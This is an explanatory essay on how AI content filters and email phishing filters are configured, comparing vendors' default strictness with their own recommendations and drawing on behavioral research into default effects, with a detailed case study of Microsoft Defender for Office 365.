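# Who decides how strict an AI safety filter is when the default is weaker than the recommendation

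## Filters, thresholds, defaults and the companies that can change them

Microsoft's filter for phishing email ships at level 1. Microsoft itself recommends level 3 or level 4, both of which are more aggressive.

Many AI products now come with filters that administrators can adjust in similar ways. A filter, which vendors also call a "guardrail", is a classifier that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and can log or block them. It may screen for hate speech, sexual content, violence, encouragement of self-harm, or prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. The threshold is the score or severity level at which the filter acts, and a stricter threshold blocks more. The default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. A recommendation is the setting the vendor advises in its documents or requires as a condition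 of some benefit. A gap is the difference between the default and a stricter recommendation from the same vendor.

People tend to keep preset options, which researchers call the default effect. So a vendor can recommend one level of protection while customers who never open the settings page run a weaker one. It is then not obvious who decided how strict the filter is, because the vendor chose the default but can cite its recommendation, while customers could have changed the setting but may not have known it existed.

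### From a score to an action

A filter gives each piece of text a score and compares it with a threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, describes a research filter that rates risk from 0 to 100. The suggested thresholds are 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, so a message that scores 45 gets through only under the loose policy. If the operator names no policy, the suggested default is 40.

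Commercial filters mostly use named levels instead of numeric thresholds, and the same name can mean opposite things on different services. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, "High" is the strictest strength because it blocks text even when the classifier has only low confidence that the text is harmful, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the administrator picks the lowest severity at which the filter acts, so Low is the strictest setting, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes it that way. Another Microsoft page describes the same mechanism but labels Low the "least restrictive" setting and High the "most restrictive", which looks like a mistake. This could mislead administrators, because Microsoft elsewhere advises them to start restrictive and relax later, and tells them to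 "begin with higher severity thresholds". Anyone who follows that literally starts with a filter that blocks only the most severe content.

The score can measure either the probability that the text is harmful or the severity of the harm. The Gemini API, the interface through which developers use Google's Gemini models, blocks text based on probability alone. Google's *Safety settings* compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The classifier might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might well consider the second more severe. Azure's four levels (safe, low, medium and high) measure severity.

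Google's cloud platform scores text from 0 to 1 on both the probability that it is harmful and the severity of the harm. In a sample output in Google's *Safety and content filters*, one response scores 0.95 for the probability that it is dangerous, which counts as high, and 0.43 for severity, which counts as medium. When a developer sets the threshold in code, the filter by default acts if either score is high enough. The web console offers only probability. If the threshold is "medium and above" and a text has a low probability of harm but a high severity, the filter configured in code blocks it, while the one configured in the console lets it through.

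Sometimes the issue is disagreement about what counts as harmful, rather than either score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter with a separate label for "controversial" content, on the grounds that safety policies vary across cultures and applications. The filter treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticizes a two-position switch as too coarse and proposes a continuous threshold between 0 and 1 instead.

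Once a score crosses the threshold, the filter can block the text or, in log-only mode, merely record it. Amazon calls log-only mode "detect mode", and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* presents it as a way to test a filter without affecting anyone. The customer looks at what the filter would have blocked, adjusts it, then switches to blocking. This is sensible advice, but a customer may never switch to blocking, and the filter then appears in the settings as active while stopping nothing. Microsoft calls its version "annotate only", and customers need Microsoft's approval to use it for the four main harm categories on Azure (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm). Google has a restricted setting that blocks nothing but still returns the scores, and a separate "Off" setting that returns no scores, which leaves the developer with no record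 of what the filter would have caught.

### A million requests at three thresholds

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. A harmful request that the filter lets through is a false negative, and a harmless one that it blocks is a false positive. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
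|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 50 | 49,950 |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 |
| Loose | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 |

The strict threshold misses only 50 harmful requests, but fewer than 2% of the 50,900 requests it blocks are harmful. The loose threshold lets half of the harmful requests through, and a third of the requests it blocks are harmful. Moving from loose to middle catches 300 more harmful requests and blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 30 for each extra harmful request caught. Moving from middle to strict blocks about 266 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught.

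The best threshold therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad should choose the strict threshold. At 100 times, the middle threshold is best, and at 10 times, the loose one is. Measuring the filter can't determine that ratio. Given the same table, the operator of a homework helper for children could reasonably choose the strict threshold, while the operator of a writing tool for crime novelists could reasonably choose the loose one.

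If only one request in ten thousand were harmful, the strict threshold would still block about 50,000 harmless requests but catch only 95 harmful ones. OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT are similarly low. About 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

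The 5% in the top row is plausible. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that a filter tested on benign traffic stopped an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of queries and 2.32% to 2.80% of responses, depending on the version. The rate for queries was lower than Qwen3Guard's in strict mode.

Many developers set the threshold at 0.5, halfway up the scale. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested other values on two widely used filters, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, and both had their highest F1 at around 0.1. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The halfway point is therefore not a special value, and an operator who weighs missed harmful items and false flags differently from F1 may do better with a threshold other than 0.1.

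Some developers make the strict setting the default. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes a filter that by default treats "potentially harmful" material, such as fictional violence, as unsafe. Switching to its permissive mode raised the share of flags that were correct from 83.0% to 96.4% on one test, but it also let borderline material through.

A strict threshold can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Microsoft classifies personal experiences related to self-harm as low-severity content, including those of people seeking professional help. Its example is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. A filter that blocks content of low severity and above would block that message.

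### Who can see and change the setting

The vendor, which supplies the model or platform, sets the first default and decides how far anyone else can change it. On Microsoft's Azure, the default for text blocks content of medium and high severity. Any customer can make the filters stricter or looser, but turning them off requires approval. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. The default also varies by product. Microsoft starts blocking at low severity for image models and offers no content filtering for certain other model types.

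An integrator builds a product on a vendor's model or platform, and can pass the vendor's settings on or change them. One integrator, the automation software company UiPath, released a preview of a harmful-content filter in May 2026 that runs on Microsoft's classifier. Customers can enable the filter in the settings of their agents (AI systems that act by operating other software), according to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) release notes. The software company WSO2 offers a gateway that applies its own thresholds to the same classifier, so the numbers entered in the gateway determine what gets through. On a severity scale from 0 to 7, WSO2's documentation shows a threshold of 3 for self-harm and 5 for sexual content, and entering -1 disables a category.

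Integrators can also change the setting in places where few people would look. On Azure, a developer can attach a filter configuration to a single request, and it overrides the deployment's configuration for that request. Microsoft also warns that an agent's own guardrail replaces that of the underlying model. In its example, both guardrails check user input and output for violence, but at different levels, and the agent's level applies. No check has been set up for the data the agent exchanges with its tools, so that data passes unscanned. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, so changing the model's filter also changes the agent's, even if nobody intended that.

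The customer, which laws often call the "deployer", is the organisation that buys the product. Its administrators can change whatever the vendor and the integrator have left adjustable, if they have the right permissions. In Foundry, the part of Azure where companies build AI applications, changing a guardrail requires the role of account owner or higher. One company can be both customer and integrator, such as a bank that buys from Microsoft and builds its own chatbot on Azure.

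End users see the output but usually not the filter's setting. When a Gemini filter blocks something, the developer's program receives an error code with the reason but not the blocked text, and the developer decides what to show the user. When the filter lets something through, the user gets no sign that a stricter setting existed.

### When a weak default is a gap

Adjustable filters are only one layer of protection. Some protections cannot be adjusted downstream. For example, the Gemini API always blocks content that endangers children. Azure customers can loosen the four main harm filters but need approval to remove them. Other protective behaviour comes from training. OpenAI trains its models to direct people in distress to crisis helplines, and administrators have no threshold to adjust for that behaviour. Google notes that its filters act as a barrier to harmful output and do not directly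 influence how the model behaves, so a model with its filters off may still refuse a harmful request.

A weak default is a gap only if the company recommends a stronger setting. In the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google says this is because the models are inherently safe enough, and it advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it. One may doubt that explanation, but the default matches Google's recommendation. Azure's filter against prompt injection hidden in documents is also off by default. Turning it on would not be enough to make it work, because the developer must also mark which parts of a prompt are documents.

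Vendors recommend settings stricter than their defaults in three ways. The simplest is advice in the documentation, as with the phishing filter. A customer who ignores this advice loses some protection but faces no other consequence.

A vendor can also require the stricter setting in return for a benefit. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over AI output, but only if they keep some filters on in certain uses. If a required filter is off by default, a customer who does nothing is not covered and may find out only when a claim arrives. Azure's filters for known text and public code are now on by default, so the risk with those is that an administrator turns one off.

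The last kind of gap arises when a vendor recommends running a separate filter alongside its model but does not include one. This is typical of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever installs the model has to get the filter, pay for the computing it uses and choose a threshold. Until someone does, the model runs without that filter and there is no threshold to adjust.

Some advice is too vague to count as a recommendation. Microsoft's tip to start with a restrictive filter and then relax it doesn't specify a level, so there is no definite setting to compare the default with.

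## What experiments show about people who are given a default

American employers can enrol new staff in a 401(k), the company's retirement savings plan, without waiting for them to sign up. The employer then has to pick a contribution rate for people who don't choose one. One company picked 3% of pay, which is less than financial advisers usually recommend. Its employees were in much the same position as a customer whose AI filter ships at a looser setting than the vendor recommends.

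Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after a company began enrolling staff in its 401(k) plan automatically. Participation rose sharply. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, report that employees became 50% more likely to take part. But a substantial fraction of the new participants kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Some of the new participants would probably have saved more if the company had not enrolled them automatically.

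A default like this can therefore raise participation but lower total savings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 employees would sign up on their own and save 6% of their pay, for an average of 3.6% across all 100. With automatic enrolment at 3%, 90 employees take part, but 70 of them stay at 3% and only 20 choose 6%, so the average falls to 3.3%. Madrian and Shea considered this a real possibility, and mention simulations from an earlier draft in which automatic enrolment could, after only a few years, leave total savings lower than under plans that make employees decide (quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck*, 2011).

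A filter that is on by default at a loose setting could have the same mixed effect. It covers customers who would never have turned a filter on, but it may also keep customers who would have chosen a strict setting at the loose one.

### What happens to savings after a few years

Later work found much smaller effects on savings than the early studies suggested. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) covers nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in the contribution rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They counted only money that stayed in the retirement system, including employer contributions that the employees got to keep.

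Saving rose by an average of 0.6% of income at the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, by 0.2% at the two that added automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment, and by 0.8% at the three that introduced both together. The average across all nine firms was 0.6%, whereas the methods of the early studies would have given 2.6%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, but they cite larger datasets that show a similar pattern.

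Two of the explanations that Choi and colleagues give are specific to pensions. People who change jobs often forfeit part of the employer's contribution, and they cash out 42% of their balances when they leave. The other two explanations are about defaults in general. Employees who started without automatic enrolment raised their contributions over time and made up much of the difference, and many people rejected the automatic increases. Earlier researchers had put acceptance at about 85%, but they mostly couldn't observe whether contributions went up on the scheduled date. In 21 firms where Choi and colleagues could observe this, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

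Acceptance also depends on details of the design. Among savers in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, it stays at 60% or more for three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees they studied may have been more aware of when each increase was due. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income without a significant rise in opt-outs, but employees who opted out also gave up a growing contribution from their employer. The employer's contribution resembles the legal protection a vendor offers to customers who keep certain filters on.

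These results are only partly reassuring about weak filter defaults, because they show that people who start with a poor default don't all stay there. A saver who catches up after three years has lost little, but tightening a chatbot's filter later doesn't undo a harmful answer that reached someone in the first month. Savers also tend to start over when they change jobs, because the new employer's plan puts them back on the lowest rate. Similarly, after a customer tightens the filter on one deployment, the next one can start at the vendor's default again.

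The best place to set a default also depends on how readily people move away from it. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) give advice on setting defaults for ordered options, such as contribution rates, when the goal is to raise the average. If people readily move away from defaults, the best default is just above the cluster of options that many would pick if forced to choose. If people tend to stay put, it should be well above that cluster. Strictness levels are also ordered, so a vendor whose customers rarely change the settings could raise average strictness a lot by shipping a strict filter. If customers do change the settings, a very strict default might lead them to loosen the filter or switch it off. Raising average strictness also isn't always the right goal, because stricter filters can produce more false positives.

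### Organ donors on paper and in hospitals

The most famous evidence on defaults comes from an online experiment on organ donation that the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. In it, 161 people said whether they would be donors. Among those who imagined moving to a state where people are donors only if they sign up, 42% ended up as donors. Among those who imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they object, 82% did. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% chose to donate. So it was the opt-in default that pulled people away from what they would otherwise have chosen, even though changing it took one click.

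Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent rates ran from about 4% to 28% in opt-in countries and from about 86% to nearly 100% in opt-out ones. But "consent" in an opt-out country covers everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it.

The difference in actual donations was far smaller. After adjusting for differences between countries in religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. That is a 16% increase, but the countries may differ in other ways. Doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, families may object, and a hospital may lack the staff to recover an organ in time. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and recommends investment in the health care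 infrastructure that transplants need. A country that switches to opt-out can therefore have many more registered donors but few or no extra transplants.

Other people may also interpret a donor registration differently depending on how it came about. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012, when doctors recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patients had registered as donors. People in New England register by signing up, which gives the family stronger evidence of what the patient wanted than an entry that exists only because nobody objected.

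For AI filters, too, the number of customers who have a setting turned on doesn't show how much harm it prevents. A vendor that turns a filter on for everyone can truthfully report that nearly all its customers have it, even though some of those filters may be in log-only mode and block nothing.

### How large the average effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-in with opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. This measure, called *d*, divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them, so studies that measure different things can be compared. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

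The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people chose the option less often when it was the default. Chance alone would explain only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained, so it would be a mistake to apply the 27-point figure to a filter.

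Publication bias is also a problem. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that found an effect, so an average of published studies may be too high. This became a public dispute in 2022, after Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications on "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and simpler labels. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations.

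Two groups reanalyzed the same data, corrected for publication bias, and got average effects close to zero. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three different corrections and got -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. A later working paper that pools several meta-analyses, listed by New Economics Papers (2025), reports a corrected average of 0.063, with large unexplained differences between studies.

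Maier and colleagues didn't analyze defaults separately, but they did analyze nudges that change the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults. After the corrections, the average effect for this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. They call the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23. These results are compatible with defaults having no effect on average or a fairly large one.

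Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism, but the only work they cite for this is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. That meta-analysis checked for missing studies using a method called trim and fill, which looks for gaps in the pattern of results and estimates what would fill them. The method suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and filling the gaps raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues applied the same method to nudges in general, the average dropped to 0.08. This difference is weak evidence that research on defaults is more reliable than the rest of the field. Such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution.

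The research methods blog Data Colada argued that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless because they mix interventions that have little in common. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that differences between interventions are an important issue. They had already written in their original letter that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

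Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the objection further. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies many negative effects that nobody published. The data would also fit if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The average effect in the positive half of the fitted curves is 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other.

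That last calculation proves less than it may seem to, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average, even if nudges backfire as often as they work. But the point about the bell curve is right, so the near-zero averages do not show that defaults have no effect. Overall, there is good evidence that defaults usually pull people towards the preset option, but poor evidence on how strongly any particular default will do so.

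### Three explanations, and what each predicts about a gap

Researchers usually explain default effects in three ways: keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as advice, and they treat it as the reference point for judging the alternatives. All three can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions when the vendor's default differs from its written advice.

If people keep defaults mainly because changing them takes effort, written advice should do little, because it doesn't make the setting any easier to change. A button that applies the recommended settings would do more. A customer whose administrators need special permission to change a filter should also keep the default more often than one whose developers can edit it freely. But effort can't be the only cause, because the default had a large effect in the organ donation experiment even when changing it took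 one click. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that harder-to-change defaults had larger effects, but they note that the studies rarely varied the difficulty. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

Some people keep a default because they never notice it. *Default pull* (2012) distinguishes this inattention from the effort of switching. The difference matters for filters because a reminder would help an administrator who doesn't know the setting exists much more than one who knows about it but can't spare two days to test a stricter level.

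The evidence that people read defaults as advice comes mainly from three studies that McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein published in 2006. In the first, people willing to donate their organs were more likely to think donation should be the default. In the other two, one on organ donation and one on retirement plans, participants learned which default a policymaker had set and inferred from it what the policymaker preferred and thought others should do. All three results were replicated in a preregistered study of 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*. Madrian and Shea likewise suspected that some employees took the 3% rate and the preset fund as investment advice.

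On this explanation, a vendor whose default is weaker than its recommendation is giving two conflicting pieces of advice. Customers who see only the settings page get the weaker advice, and may believe they're following the vendor's judgement. Customers who also read the documentation have to work out which one the vendor means, and might conclude that the default suits most organisations and the recommendation is for unusually cautious ones. Moving the recommendation from the documentation to the settings page, beside the control, should then have a large effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them, so a customer who suspects that a vendor chose a loose default to avoid complaints should be quicker to change it.

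The replication added a group that saw no default. Participants treated a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. If that carries over to software, customers may not take a filter that is off by default as advice to leave it off. A filter that is on at its lowest level by default could be more misleading, because it looks as though somebody considered the levels and chose that one.

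The reference-point explanation relies on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million requests, moving from the loose threshold to the middle one catches 300 more harmful requests but blocks 8,991 more harmless ones. A customer who starts at the loose threshold experiences the extra blocked requests as a loss and may stay there, while a customer who starts at the middle threshold would experience the 300 extra misses as the loss and may also stay. The same organisation could therefore keep either threshold, depending on where it started. If loss aversion drives the effect, advice should work best before a product launches, when nobody is used to either threshold.

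Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies whose design made the default look like a recommendation or like the status quo. Two trained raters judged this from descriptions of the studies, without measuring what participants thought, so the evidence is suggestive at most. Under all three explanations, many customers would keep a weak default, so observing that they do can't show which one is right. A vendor could find out by changing one thing at a time, such as the number of clicks, the position of the advice or the moment when customers see it.

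Telling people about the default may not make much difference by itself. According to a review of the evidence in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), people are just as susceptible to a nudge when someone tells them about it. The effect depends on whether they already wanted the option that the nudge favours. A hospital that is already worried about harmful output might therefore act on a recommendation that a games company ignores.

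### Do professionals behave the same way?

Most of this research is about people making choices for themselves as employees, patients or shoppers. The people who set filters are administrators and developers, who choose for others as part of their job. They might know more and rely less on the default.

People who configure an AI safety filter could rely on the default more than employees do when choosing a retirement contribution rate. The employees are saving for their own retirement, whereas the person configuring a filter may never meet anyone it fails, and may set it up once and never return to it. But a company that buys an AI product may have a security team that reviews every setting before launch.

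Time pressure may matter too. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) combined four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, with four pilot studies. When people had to decide quickly, they were more likely to take the desired action if it was the default. When they had longer, the default made little or no difference. By that logic, a developer rushing to ship a prototype should be more likely to keep the default than a team doing a formal review. If the prototype then goes live without a review, the setting chosen in a hurry stays in place.

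In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, the effects of defaults did not differ reliably between choices that benefit the chooser and choices that benefit others, or between laboratory and field studies. This indirect evidence makes it somewhat less worrying that administrators choose for other people. But with 58 datasets that differ in so many ways, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

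No published experiment appears to have studied how developers or administrators configure AI filters. Vendors have released figures on how many organisations keep a security protection after it becomes the default, but these figures have no comparison group. The claim that customers leave AI filters at weak settings because those are the defaults is therefore an inference from research on other choices, such as pensions and organ donation. The inference is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

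A vendor could measure the default's effect fairly easily by randomly giving new accounts either the current default or the recommended level, then checking after three months how many customers had changed the setting and in which direction. If most customers who started at the recommended level kept it and had few complaints about blocked content, it would be hard to argue that the weaker default reflects what customers want. If many of them loosened the filter within weeks, the vendor would have a good reason to keep the weaker default and perhaps to reconsider its recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that people who design choices are often wrong about how strongly a default will influence people, so vendors shouldn't rely on their own guesses about the result.

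## Microsoft's email phishing filter, which ships below both recommended levels

Companies that use Microsoft's email service can get extra filtering, called Defender for Office 365, within their subscription or as an add-on. Microsoft publishes a table that shows the default for each email security setting beside two recommended levels, Standard and Strict. It describes Standard as suitable for most users and Strict as a more aggressive profile for selected users, such as likely targets of attacks.

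| Setting | Default | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing threshold (1 to 4) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bulk-mail threshold | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary phishing | Junk folder | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| Impersonation of a protected person or domain | No action | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| Ordinary spam | Junk folder | Junk folder | Quarantine |
| High-confidence phishing | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine |

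Quarantine is a holding area outside the mailbox. Recipients can open the Junk folder freely, but they have to get a message released from quarantine before it reaches them. Microsoft reports that users are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in a Junk message than in a quarantined one. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so the number of extra clicks is unclear, but the figure is evidence against sending ordinary phishing to Junk by default.

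A lower number makes the bulk mail threshold stricter, which is the opposite of how the other numeric threshold works. Microsoft gives newsletters and other bulk mail a complaint score, and the filter acts on anything that scores at or above the threshold. A newsletter that scores 6 reaches the inbox under the default, goes to Junk under Standard, and goes to quarantine under Strict.

Impersonation means writing from an address that resembles someone else's, such as a finance director's with one letter changed. Defender can check for this, but the default policy lists no people or domains to protect, and the default action is to do nothing. By default, Defender also learns who each user normally corresponds with, but Microsoft leaves off the setting that would use this information to stop impersonators.

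### What the four phishing levels change

The classifier identifies messages as phishing with low, medium, high or very high confidence. At level 1, the default, the filter takes more severe action as the confidence rises. At level 2, the filter treats high-confidence messages as if the confidence were very high. Level 3 extends this to medium confidence and level 4 to low confidence.

Suppose an email asks the recipient to log in to release a parcel, and the classifier has medium confidence that it is phishing. Levels 1 and 2 give it the milder treatment for medium confidence, while levels 3 and 4 treat it as near-certain phishing. As Microsoft describes them, the levels don't make the classifier better at recognising phishing, so an email it classifies as ordinary would get through at all four.

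Microsoft warns that false positives become more likely with each level but gives no rates. Its description of the levels also doesn't explain what happens to a message at each degree of confidence. An administrator considering a move from level 1 to level 2 asked about this in a Microsoft forum thread, *Advanced phishing thresholds in anti-phishing policies in Microsoft Defender for Office 365*. This matters because only administrators can release what Microsoft calls high-confidence phishing from quarantine, whereas under Standard users can release ordinary phishing themselves. If "very high confidence" corresponds to that stricter category, a harmless message that the classifier flags with medium confidence would be much harder to recover at level 3 than at level 1.

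Microsoft's recommendations also differ slightly from each other. One comes from Secure Score, Microsoft's rating of how securely a customer has configured its products. Augmentt, a company that reports on customers' Microsoft security settings, lists the Secure Score recommendation as a phishing threshold of 2 or higher. The default is below both recommendations, and a customer at level 2 would meet the Secure Score one but still fall short of Standard.

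### Where the default already matches

Many of the default settings match both recommended levels. At all three levels, Microsoft quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing, and removes phishing messages that it doesn't identify until after delivery. Some older spam rules, such as one that marks empty messages as spam, are off at all three levels, so leaving them off follows the recommendation.

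Microsoft overrides its customers' settings for the most dangerous mail. The filter quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing even if an administrator has put the sender on an allowed list. Microsoft says it does this on the customer's behalf, and that the false positive rate for high-confidence phishing is low. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a similar approach to a newer threat, emails containing prompt injection aimed at AI assistants. The filter for these emails is on by default and quarantines high-confidence detections.

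Microsoft tends to ship strict settings where its classifier is confident and weaker ones where it is less sure, which is a reasonable way to limit false positives. But this doesn't explain every gap. For example, both recommended levels turn on a note telling recipients that they don't often get email from a sender, while the default leaves it off. The note blocks nothing, so it can't make anyone miss a legitimate message. Microsoft does acknowledge that when an email has several recipients, the note might reveal something about who writes to whom.

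Only part of impersonation protection needs the customer's input. Microsoft can't know who a company's finance director is, so the customer has to list the people to protect. But Standard and Strict automatically protect all the domains the customer owns from impersonation, and Microsoft could presumably do the same in the default policy.

By default, a new anti-spam policy quarantines ordinary phishing emails if an administrator creates the policy in the web portal, but sends them to the Junk folder if the administrator uses PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool.

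### A stricter default for new customers only

Even for customers without Defender, Microsoft's email service includes a filter that rejects emails with certain types of attachment that attackers often use. Microsoft's table shows the filter as on in all three columns, but the default has an asterisk. In the default policy, the filter is on only for organisations created after December 1, 2023. It is also on in new policies that any customer creates.

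An organisation that joined earlier and never changed its default policy may therefore still have the filter off, while one that bought the same product a month later could have it on without changing anything. The earlier customer's administrator could easily miss this, because the table appears to show no gap to anyone who overlooks the asterisk.

Microsoft had a plausible reason to leave existing customers' settings alone. The filter rejects the whole message, so a company that has exchanged a certain type of file for years could find its suppliers' emails bouncing. New customers have no such routine to disrupt. But if people tend to keep defaults, the existing customers who never chose a setting are also the least likely to learn that Microsoft now favors a different one.

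Microsoft has changed other defaults for everyone. In 2021 it introduced a basic package, Built-in protection, and turned it on for new and existing customers. The package checks links and attachments but doesn't raise the phishing threshold. In its notice, as reposted in HANDS ON tek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, Microsoft emphasised the low impact on end users. In August 2023 it also made quarantine the default for high-confidence phishing sent between colleagues, while letting administrators opt out. Microsoft is therefore willing to change a default for existing customers, at least when it expects few complaints.

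### Handing the choice back to Microsoft

Microsoft offers its recommended settings as two preset policies, Standard and Strict, so customers don't have to enter them one by one. Neither policy applies to anyone until an administrator turns it on and assigns it to everyone or to chosen users.

Customers can't edit most of a preset's settings, and Microsoft updates them automatically. In March 2023, for example, Microsoft turned on quarantine notifications for users on either preset who had them off. A customer who chooses a preset is therefore delegating future decisions as well as the current one. If Microsoft ever loosened Standard, users on it would get the looser version too.

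Presets also take priority over a customer's own policies. If an administrator gives the finance team a custom policy with a phishing threshold of 4 and later assigns the whole company to the Standard preset without exempting the finance team, that team's threshold drops to 3.

Microsoft provides a configuration analyser for customers who keep their own policies. It lists each setting that falls below Standard or Strict next to the recommended value, which makes the recommendation harder to overlook, and lets the administrator apply that value in a few clicks. Since September 2024, administrators have also been able to see how a different bulk-mail threshold or impersonation setting would have affected their past mail before they change it, though Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the phishing threshold.

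The only public adoption figures appear to come from *Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365* (Saini, 2021), a post on Microsoft's product blog. More than 18,000 tenants (organisations' accounts) had enabled a preset since the 2020 launch. Saini calls this "tremendous adoption" but doesn't say how many tenants could have enabled one, so the share is unknown. A tenant may also count if it assigned the preset to only a few users. Customers had used the analyser to make 290,000 policy changes across more than 26,000 tenants, or about 11 each. Administrators who open such a tool are probably more interested in security than most, so these numbers are weak evidence about the rest.

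Saini also estimates that 20% of phishing emails reach users' mailboxes because of poorly configured policies, often old ones. The examples are of customers who had weakened their own protection, such as a European organisation that let mail from 198 domains bypass the filters, so it would be wrong to blame the defaults. Microsoft is still working on this risk of giving customers control. Its *Enhancements to the Protection and Posture Insights report*, from November 2026, describes a new view that shows how many phishing messages such exceptions let through. Only customers on the more expensive plan can use it.

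CISA's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, a set of security requirements from the US government's cybersecurity agency, applies to civilian federal agencies that use Defender. They must turn on both presets, assign every user to one of them and put sensitive accounts on Strict. An agency can exempt other users only if it gives them comparable protection through a custom policy. Microsoft, not CISA, decides what is in the presets, including the threshold.

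### Is there a good case for level 1?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have explained publicly why the phishing threshold starts at 1. It says that, in general, it doesn't make every default as strict as possible because security settings can interfere with people's work or block important activities, and because some customers need to keep older configurations.

A phishing filter that wrongly holds back an invoice or a job offer can do real damage, and the recipient may not know to look for it. In *Do Anti-Phishing Advanced Thresholds Affect Anti-Spam Detections in MDO?* (2025), an administrator using the name Zack A reports that a large volume of email was being flagged as high-confidence phishing, and the vast majority of it seemed harmless. This is one customer's complaint and doesn't establish that a high threshold was the cause, but it suggests that false positives may be a serious problem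 in some cases even though Microsoft's average rate is low.

Stocker (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, provides better evidence that false positives affect what customers do. Stocker, a consultant, wrote the post with Microsoft's product team, drawing on hundreds of deployments and recovery jobs. Among organisations that don't use the presets, he finds the threshold "stuck at 1 forever" because of initial false positives. If that is right, some customers are at level 1 because they disliked stricter settings, and the default effect isn't the whole explanation. Stocker still recommends moving to 3 or 4.

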